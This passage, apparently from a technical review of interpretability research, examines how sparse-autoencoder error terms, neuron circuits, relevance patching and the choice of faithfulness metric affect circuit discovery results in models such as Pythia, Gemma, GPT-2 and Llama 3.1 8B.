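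The objection to including error terms is that a circuit gets credit for things it does not explain. If training went so badly that no feature in any of Pythia's 19 SAEs ever became active, the error terms would contain all of every activation except a constant. A circuit of 19 error terms per token position would then have a faithfulness of 1, with very few nodes and no features.

Error terms let the graph reproduce the model's computation exactly, which justifies including them while searching for a circuit, but not counting them as explained when scoring it. A faithfulness score computed with error terms shows whether the search found the right places in the model. Measuring how much of the behaviour the features account for requires removing the error terms.

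### The curves with errors removed

For both of their models, Marks and colleagues plotted faithfulness against circuit size with all error terms included, with the attention and MLP errors removed, and with every error removed. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited harm. Also removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the models and lowered the highest faithfulness the circuits reached, so adding more features did not make up for the loss.

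Their measurements of individual SAEs suggest why the residual stream is different. They replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss on ordinary text rose.

| SAEs in Pythia-70M | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

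The attention SAE in layer 4 misses 17% of the variance but raises the model's loss by only 0.01. The residual stream SAE in layer 2 misses only 4% but raises the loss by 0.55, which means the probability of the correct next token falls by roughly 40% on average. An attention or MLP output is one contribution among many, whereas the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass to later ones, so a bad reconstruction there affects all the information later layers receive. These figures are for one SAE at a time, but a circuit without error terms relies on reconstructions at every layer.

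### What the error terms carry

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a follow-up on Gemma-2-2B, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what the residual stream errors contribute to agreement across a relative clause. They left the whole model running and mean-ablated only those errors at the last token ("hate" in "The girls that the assistants hate"), in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, although they had not changed any feature directly.

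They then kept the errors ablated and reset a few features to their values in a normal run. Resetting about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. One of the important features in these layers responds to plural subjects. Evidently, much of what the errors contribute passes through these interpretable features, which get part of their information about the subject from uninterpretable nodes.

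Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues suspect that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE for a single layer misses the unfinished versions. They think it less likely that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs failed to learn, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same thing in a very common grammatical task. Their experiment cannot settle the matter, because resetting the features might repair one route while a second route runs through the errors alone. That would also explain why the recovery is incomplete.

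The damage builds up over layers. Ablating the errors in a few neighbouring layers among the first ten left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, but ablating all the errors from layer 11 to layer 18 reduced it to about 0.3. An SAE can therefore look adequate when tested alone but fail when used together with SAEs at other layers.

These scores cover only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which Gemma clearly favoured the right verb. The researchers selected these prompts because they average faithfulness prompt by prompt, and the fraction becomes erratic when the model hardly prefers either verb, since the denominator is then close to zero. The selection lowered the score of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, with its error terms, from 0.83 to 0.53. On the selected prompts, the circuit worked about half of the time and failed almost completely otherwise.

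### Following the edges back in GPT-2 small

Even where the features carry the information, the edges between them may not explain the model's prediction. A replication on GPT-2 small tested this by reading circuits backwards from the output. For a single prompt, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the loss, kept the strongest features in each part of each layer, and computed the edges between them, correcting for effects that would otherwise be counted twice. They reasoned that if such a graph explains a prediction, the last feature before the output should favour the predicted token, and each step back should give a further reason for the prediction.

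They tried five prompts, and the strongest final feature matched the model's predicted token in only two. After "Copyright (C", it was a feature for closing parentheses, and after the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, it was a feature that promoted "question". Even these two graphs stopped making sense one step further back, where two of the three strongest inputs in each had no clear meaning and the third was a feature for casual exclamations.

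The researchers concluded that SAEs for separate layers give local approximations that do not chain into full explanations, and that circuits need dictionaries that span several layers. The failure is real, but the evidence does not fully support their diagnosis. They used only five prompts and did not run a cross-layer dictionary on them for comparison. They also differentiated the loss on a single prompt instead of contrasting two sentences. Contrasting "girl" with "girls" cancels everything the two sentences share, whereas the loss on one prompt reflects anything that makes the next token more or less likely. This alone may have made the graph harder to read.

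### Keeping only the residual stream

If errors build up along a chain, one response is to place SAEs only in the residual stream, as the project on Gemma 9B did. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does the same in image classifiers, but with an SAE at every layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token.

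The nodes of their graph are residual stream features and error terms, and edges connect only neighbouring layers. Attention and the feed-forward layers have no nodes. They affect the graph only through the derivatives that determine the edge weights, so the circuit shows that one feature leads to another but not which part of the layer is responsible.

Kim and colleagues also average each feature over all the tokens in the image, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster. Averaging suits images, where many patches contain much the same thing, but it would work badly for subject-verb agreement. "The girl that the assistants" and "The girls that the assistant" each contain one singular and one plural noun, and averaging over positions would discard most of the information about which noun is the subject.

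To find a circuit, the researchers choose the most important nodes in the last layer, then the nodes in the previous layer with the strongest edges to them, and so on back to the start. They tested the method on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table shows faithfulness for three vision models, as a percentage averaged over a range of circuit sizes and capped at 100.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
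| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features chosen by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features chosen by edges to later nodes | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, by edges and with corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The paper reports an improvement in faithfulness of up to 1.6 times. That figure is for CLIP, where correcting the gradients raises the score from 52.2 to 82.3. The gain for the other two models is about 1.3 times. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and the correction rescales or cuts some of the paths they follow backwards through the model. The comparison is between two ways of estimating importance in the same graph, so it does not show that a circuit in the residual stream is more faithful than one with attention and MLP nodes.

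The result also does not settle the debate about error terms. Dropping the attention and MLP SAEs removes the errors that mattered least in Pythia-70M and keeps the ones that mattered most. Since the remaining error terms are still available as nodes, we cannot tell from a score of 94.1 how well the features would do without them.

Kim and colleagues added a check that the agreement experiments lacked. They ablated the circuit's nodes in one layer and measured how far the activations of its later nodes fell. The average drop was about 54% for the final method, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. This at least partly tests whether the nodes in a circuit influence one another, which a faithfulness score does not measure.

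### When can a reconstruction replace the activation?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, take the strict position and discard the error term altogether. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and ask whether this substitute still says enough about the original model to guarantee a limit on its loss. Leaving out the allowance for a finite sample, their bound is

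$$R(M) \le R(P) + g + \Delta\eta .$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, $R(P)$ is the substitute's, and $g$ is the average difference between the two losses on the same text. The substitute may use only features that appeared in an earlier calibration sample. The last term covers new text that needs other features, where $\eta$ is how often this happens and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss it could cause. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a layer as certifiable if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

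A poor reconstruction weakens the bound in two ways, because it raises both $R(P)$ and $g$. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, the original model's loss is 5.29 bits and the substitute's is 15.71, a gap of 10.42. Adding this gap to the substitute's loss gives more than 26 bits. The next table shows how this changes with depth. "Same top token" is the share of cases in which the substitute and the original model rank the same token first.

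| Layer | Loss gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited data (bits) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

Layers 4 to 16 can never pass, however much text the researchers collect, while layers 20 to 30 can. This is partly because an error in an early layer has more layers left in which to grow. But the later reconstructions are also better to begin with, since they stay closer to the original even when the two are compared only one or two layers further on.

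The early layers may look worse here than they should. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest features for each token to treat all their models alike, but the SAEs for Llama-3-8B normally use 192. Layer 16 misses the threshold by only 0.08 bits, so it might well pass with 192 features. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since in GPT-2 small the bound depends only weakly on the layer.

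The threshold is very lenient. Layer 20 passes even though the substitute's most likely token differs from the original model's nearly two-thirds of the time. A pass therefore gives little assurance about a particular circuit, especially because the threshold applies to average loss on web text. Choosing the right verb form affects only a small fraction of tokens, so a reconstruction could lose all information about whether the subject is singular or plural and hardly change the average.

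## Neurons against sparse features in Llama 3.1 8B

A circuit made of the model's own neurons has no error terms, because nothing needs reconstructing. Marks and colleagues found that their neuron circuits were many times larger than their feature circuits, which seemed to rule this option out. In a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Arora and colleagues reran the agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They changed which numbers count as neurons and how they estimated each neuron's importance. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and SAE features no longer had an advantage.

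### Before and after the last projection

A feed-forward layer in Llama computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU multiplies each number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The 14,336 entries of $h$ are the MLP activations. The 4,096 entries of $m$ are the MLP output, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The original baseline used entries of $m$ as its MLP "neurons", whereas Arora and colleagues used the entries of $h$.

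*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains what makes the axes of $h$ a privileged basis. In a network with two linear steps, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$, rotating the intermediate vector with a matrix $O$ and then undoing the rotation leaves the function unchanged, since $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. The axes of the intermediate vector are therefore arbitrary, and there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

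The argument fails if a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate between the two steps. ReLU, for instance, turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result depends on the axes, so aligning meaningful quantities with them can lower the training loss. No such function acts on the entries of $m$. They go into a sum, and the matrices of later layers could undo a rotation.

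This also suggests why the old baseline needed so many nodes. An active neuron adds a multiple of one column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the MLP output, and that column usually has nonzero values in nearly all 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of MLP activations can preserve the neuron's contribution with one node, whereas a circuit of MLP outputs may need thousands.

Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs when integrated gradients was the attribution method for both. Marks and colleagues had found an equally large gap between features and neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

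The two kinds of circuit also differed in where their nodes were. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, which is late for working out whether a subject is plural. The highest-scoring MLP activations were spread more evenly through the model.

### RelP step by step

Neuron circuits found by integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, even with MLP activations. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) did in *RelP*.

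An ordinary gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a neuron, including the response of every later normalisation factor and attention weight. In a deep model this makes it noisy. RelP treats those factors as constants, with the values they happen to have on the input in question. On the agreement benchmark, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and record the activations.
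2. Freeze the nonlinear parts for the backward pass. Normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, and RelP treats the divisor as a constant. It does the same with the factor $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU and with the attention weights, so each attention head becomes a fixed weighted sum.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the feed-forward layer multiplies its two branches. This is the half rule.
4. Take one backward pass from the metric, and multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its values on the two sentences.
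5. Average these scores over the training pairs, keep the neurons with the highest scores, and measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuit in the original model.

Steps 2 and 3 do not change the forward pass. The last step uses the original model, so a flaw in the linearised version can cause RelP to select the wrong neurons, but it cannot make a bad circuit look faithful.

A single gated unit shows what the half rule does. Suppose the gate value is $g = 2$ and the other branch has the value $u = 5$. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the activation is $h = 0.88 \times 2 \times 5 = 8.8$. With the 0.88 frozen, the gradient with respect to $g$ is $0.88 \times 5 = 4.4$, and multiplying by $g$ gives an attribution of 8.8. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$, and multiplying by $u$ also gives 8.8. Each branch gets credit for the whole activation, so the attributions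 sum to 17.6, twice the activation. Halving both gradients gives each branch an attribution of 4.4, so the sum equals the activation of 8.8.

The doubling does not depend on these numbers. Both branches are linear in the layer's input $x$, so with $\sigma$ frozen, scaling $x$ by $\alpha$ scales $h$ by $\alpha^2$. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions then gives $x \cdot \nabla h = 2h$ for any weights. Without the half rule, credit would double each time it passed back through a gated layer, so credit along a path through ten such layers would grow 1,024-fold.

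The proof covers attributions measured from zero. In the paired benchmark, RelP uses the difference between two sentences instead, so the attributions may not add up to the change in activation. If the second sentence changes $u$ from 5 to 1 and leaves $g$ at 2, the activation falls by $0.88 \times 2 \times 4 = 7.04$, but the half rule assigns only 3.52 to $u$. This error matters only if it changes the ranking of the neurons.

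Freezing the attention weights is another limitation, because it leaves out a neuron's effect on which tokens an attention head attends to. The clause-boundary features that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M may work partly this way. The omission probably matters little on this benchmark, since the boundary is in the same place in every sentence of a template and mean ablation leaves it intact.

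RelP can estimate the effects of real interventions much more accurately than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the methods on the task in which a model must recall which of two people receives something. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also does well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for circuit methods.

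However, when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran RelP on agreement in Pythia-70M, following the setup of Marks and colleagues, they found much the same gap between features and the old neuron baseline as before. Pythia-70M is much smaller than Llama, but the result suggests that switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations mattered more than improving the attribution method.

### The benchmark rerun

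Arora and colleagues took their SAEs from a public collection of 256 that He, Shu and colleagues introduced in *Llama Scope* (2024). They used the version with dictionaries eight times as wide as the activation vector, which gives about 32,000 features per SAE. For each of the four agreement tasks, they used 300 sentence pairs to find circuits and 40 others to test them. As in the original test, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, plotted faithfulness and completeness against circuit size, and included an error term in an SAE circuit if the term's attribution score was high enough.

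With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and a five-word sentence has about 2.3 million such nodes. RelP also improved circuits built from MLP outputs and residual stream coordinates. It slightly improved circuits built from SAE features on MLP outputs, but did not improve those built from SAE features on the residual stream.

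The test sets are small, with 160 pairs across the four tasks. The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. Each circuit has nodes of one kind only, so a circuit of MLP activations is tested with all the attention heads still running. Those heads have to carry the subject's number to the position of the verb, and the graph does not show how they do it. SAEs on MLP outputs are therefore the closest comparison, since attention keeps running in their tests too. The test is harder for a circuit in the residual stream, because ablating the residual stream cuts off everything that earlier layers have computed.

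The error terms, by contrast, favor the SAE features, since each one counts as a single node but preserves a whole vector. The neurons still matched the SAE features.

Arora and colleagues also tried finding circuits without the second sentence of each pair, since real text rarely comes with a matching counterfactual. They measured each neuron's contribution from a baseline of zero. MLP activations needed considerably smaller circuits than any of the alternatives, including SAE features, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The order was the same when they tested the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. This is only a first step towards ordinary text, because the sentences still came from templates and the metric still compared the singular and plural forms of one verb, so the researchers had to know which behaviour they were looking for.

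Checks on two Gemma models gave similar but slightly weaker results. In Gemma-2-2B, MLP activations again produced circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues describe the activation circuits as approaching the performance of circuits from SAEs with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. In Gemma-2-9B, where they tested only the smaller dictionaries, they call the neurons competitive.

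### Testing the edges

Marks and colleagues' faithfulness test ignored edges, which Arora and colleagues tried to include. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and computed how much of each neuron's attribution comes from each earlier neuron. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and an attribution of 2, and an earlier neuron supplies 1 of the 4, the edge between them gets a weight of 0.5. They then kept the strongest edges and removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

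They compared three ways to compute the weights: integrated gradients, RelP with all indirect routes included, and RelP with the routes through intermediate feed-forward layers blocked. The blocked version did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about $10^5$ edges, which the paper gives as 10% of the candidates.

That percentage doesn't fit the other figures. A thousand neurons form $1000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs, which matches the paper's stated maximum of $5 \times 10^5$ candidate edges, and $10^5$ is 20% of that. Edges can only run forward through the model, so each pair counts once. Counting both directions would give $10^6$ pairs and a share of 10%. The true share may well exceed 20%, because neurons can't influence others in the same layer or at earlier tokens. If the percentage is right instead, the circuit has at most about 50,000 edges.

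The test also measures the edges only indirectly. Arora and colleagues define ablation as overwriting neurons, without cutting any edges, so the edges affect the score only by determining which neurons stay. With 100,000 edges, each of the 1,000 neurons would have 200 on average, so most neurons could lose many edges without dropping out. Two graphs with the same neurons and different edges would get the same score. The result shows that the blocked version of RelP gives weights that are useful for choosing neurons, which is some evidence for the edges but does not test the connections themselves.

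### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple task, and a circuit for it reveals little about reasoning. Arora and colleagues took a harder case from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which included the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features write to several later layers, and found that the model first recalls the state and then its capital.

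Arora and colleagues looked for the same two steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions of this kind and traced each one without a counterfactual. Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of it. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many positions.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 that seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted those into six groups, which match the categories in the study of Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the descriptions fit their groups only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end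 in "un".

To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. This changed the top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes agreed with the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

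Strikingly, the same six groups appear in a different model and without a dictionary. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. They also chose the steering factor separately for each group, which makes an effect easier to find. The steering results show that these neurons can change the answer in the expected way, but not how much of the normal computation goes through them or what the other 234 neurons do.

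*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, removes most of these human choices with a program that groups and labels the neurons automatically. For each neuron, the program records which input tokens contribute to its activation and which output logits it raises or lowers. It then clusters neurons with similar records, and language models write and score a description of each cluster.

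The researchers ran the program with 64 clusters on the whole set of state-capital questions. On the Dallas question, the unaltered model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a cluster for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Most clusters had little effect on their own. The researchers used the same intervention for every cluster, which makes this result more convincing than the earlier one, although they still chose the number of clusters by hand.

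### Are the neurons as readable as the features?

Sparse circuits appeal to researchers because people might be able to read them, but the agreement results only show that sparse circuits and neuron circuits are about equally small. We also can't tell which kind is easier to read from the human ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, because they did not cover MLP activations. Arora and colleagues did not repeat the ratings.

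They inspected a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, the circuit contains middle-layer neurons that respond to grammatical number, including one for plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the strongest neurons are in the last few layers and relate to verbs and pronouns. This resembles the Pythia circuit, where early nodes detect the subject's number and late ones promote a verb form.

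The automatic labels would not have made this clear. The label for the plural-noun neuron's positive activations mentions "words indicating qualities or categories", and the researchers learned what the neuron does only from its highest-activating examples. Another important neuron has negative values on plural subjects in English. Its positive values are less clear, but seem to mark plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A neuron in a gated layer can take either sign, and each sign may need its own label, so a circuit of 200 neurons could need up to 400.

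Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compare neurons and transcoder features more systematically in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units and tested how easily the text that activates a unit can be distinguished from other text. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the examples that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. A neuron with a clear label may therefore mean something else when it is only moderately active in a particular circuit.

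They also looked for 1,500 specific two-word phrases. For about three quarters of the phrases, the best transcoder feature had its strongest activation on the phrase itself. This almost never happened for neurons, even though the best neuron usually predicted very accurately whether the phrase was present. Dictionaries seem to represent some narrow concepts that no single neuron does. But many transcoder features are near copies of neurons, so features and neurons overlap more than the usual contrast between them suggests.

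Neuron circuits are also large. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive one still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A neuron circuit with 200 nodes and a faithfulness near 1 scores far better than the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand. But labelling 200 nodes and checking the labels is much more work, and the explanation would still leave out the attention heads.

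The tie between neurons and features also may not hold for other SAEs. Llama Scope includes dictionaries with 128,000 features, four times as many as those in the Llama experiment. These might have done better, although increasing the number of features from 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with a different training objective, or a transcoder, could also produce smaller circuits than either the neurons or the SAE features in this experiment. Arora and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new dictionary method should compare it with MLP activations, a baseline that recent circuit studies had mostly left out.

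## How far a faithfulness score depends on the way it is measured

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features under the same scoring rule. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) instead took circuits that other researchers had already published and changed only the scoring rule.

Their main case was the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for recalling which of two people receives something. In the original test, this circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and the wrong name. This percentage is calculated without subtracting the baseline that Marks and colleagues use.

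### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when measuring faithfulness. They must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, and at which token positions. They must also decide whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared made the same six choices.

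| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower (statistically significant only for nodes) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Steadily higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

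Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of what they proposed. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

The inserted value matters because it helps define the task. Pythia-2.8B uses one of the other circuits to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it answered correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. It was never right when they resampled, because the inserted activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate the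 recall, so this score doesn't refute them.

Even the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". It was compiled from a program, so the purpose of every edge is known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit can therefore omit this edge under resampling, which leaves the positions intact, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys them.

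An earlier benchmark had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit while testing search algorithms that used resampling, so the algorithms lost points for leaving it out. After Miller and colleagues corrected the benchmark's circuit and made all three algorithms score edges, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Scores above 1 and averages that hide failures

Suppose some attention heads together add 5 to the logit difference, others together subtract 1, and the fully ablated model scores 0. The full model then scores 4. A circuit with only the helpful heads scores 5, so its faithfulness is 5/4 = 1.25. If the circuit also misses a helpful head worth 1, it scores 4 and its faithfulness is exactly 1, even though it lacks both that head and the heads that subtract.

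Errors can also cancel across sentences. If the full model scores 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit scores 8 on one and 0 on the other, both average 4. Faithfulness is again 1, but the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. The circuit from Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. The middle half of its faithfulness scores on individual sentences spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

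*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the largest outliers to sentences on which the full model itself shows almost no effect, the same problem that led Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues to select their prompts. Dividing by such a small effect can produce an extreme score even when the circuit's error is no larger than usual. For example, suppose the full model scores 4, 4, 4 and 0.1 on four sentences, and the circuit scores 3, 3, 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 10/12.1 = 0.83. Dividing first gives 0.75 for each of the first three sentences and 10 for the last, an average of 3.06, although the circuit is off by only 0.9 on the last sentence and by 1 on each of the others.

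In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found an agreement sentence on which faithfulness was 0.27 away from the ideal with 31 edges and about 80 away with a larger circuit. They recommend averaging before dividing, which reduces the effect of such cases. But averaging first also lets the 8 and the 0 cancel, so a researcher who does this should also report how far the circuit's raw score differs from the model's on individual sentences.

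### When two metrics disagree

A logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution, and 0 means a perfect match. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.8, "is" 0.1 and a third token 0.1. A circuit gives them 0.16, 0.02 and 0.82. "Are" is eight times as likely as "is" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit looks perfect. The KL divergence is

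$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.16} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.02} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.82} \approx 1.24,$$

which is large, because the circuit usually predicts something other than a verb.

The reverse can happen when both verbs are unlikely. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.02 and "is" 0.01, and the circuit swaps the two. The circuit then gives the wrong verb the higher probability, but the KL divergence is only about 0.007 because the other 97% of the distribution hasn't changed.

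The choice may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with the KL divergence and reached the same conclusions, although in Pythia-160M the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero, which made the divergence infinite.

### The target can decide which model looks simpler

Researchers often ask how many edges a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 small on the task from Wang and colleagues. Both started from the same checkpoint and were trained further on the same billion tokens, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Adversarial training perturbs the token embeddings to make prediction harder and trains the model to predict well despite the perturbation. Both versions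 still chose the right name more than 99% of the time.

Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG and tested circuits at a fixed series of sizes, each roughly twice the one before. The table gives the smallest tested size at which a circuit reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

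The ordinary model looks simpler at 70%, the two are level at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model looks far simpler at 90% and 95%. The scores behind the table are closer together than the edge counts:

| Edges | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

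At 1,000 edges, the scores differ by only 0.04. Because the ordinary model's curve is almost flat from there to 8,000 edges, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in the number of edges needed to reach 95%. The adversarially trained model's curve passes 95% at 2,000 edges but drops to 92% at 4,000. If the score had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, that model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

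At high targets, the direction of the result is more certain than its size. All four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks needed fewer edges than the ordinary one at 90% and 95%, as did a model trained on different text. But the ordinary model scores better on the area under the whole curve, 0.87 to 0.60, because that measure also counts small circuits that recover little of the behaviour.

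Elimadi regards anything with a faithfulness below 85% as a partial subgraph, not a faithful circuit. Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node agreement circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21, which would be only a partial subgraph by that standard.

### New inputs, different circuits

The scores above all come from circuits that stay fixed during the test, but a small change in the data can make the search produce a different graph. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this with a copying task. The model sees five words, a sixth, ten distractors and then the first five again, and it must supply the sixth. The words come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. Running the search on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

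The circuits came from ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time if resampling them barely changes the output. Each circuit did better than all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. This shows that not every subgraph of that size works equally well, but it is a weak test because the random edges did not have to connect to one another. A few per cent of a model's edges, chosen at random, will rarely contain a complete route from the repeated words to the answer. Connected random circuits would make a stronger baseline.

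In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency band. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another dataset from their band as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. To test whether this meant that the model handles rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on that band (by 0.756).

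To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in what they could do. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the main experiment on subject-verb agreement, where circuits again differed in their edges but mostly worked across frequency bands.

The benefit from the added edges depends heavily on the type of ablation. The gain was 0.756 with resampling, 0.141 with mean ablation and 0.004 with zero ablation. It was so small with zero ablation because the larger models hardly worked at all once so many activations were set to zero. The choice of search threshold mattered less. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed the share of the benefit that carried over to other bands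 by at most 5.5 percentage points.

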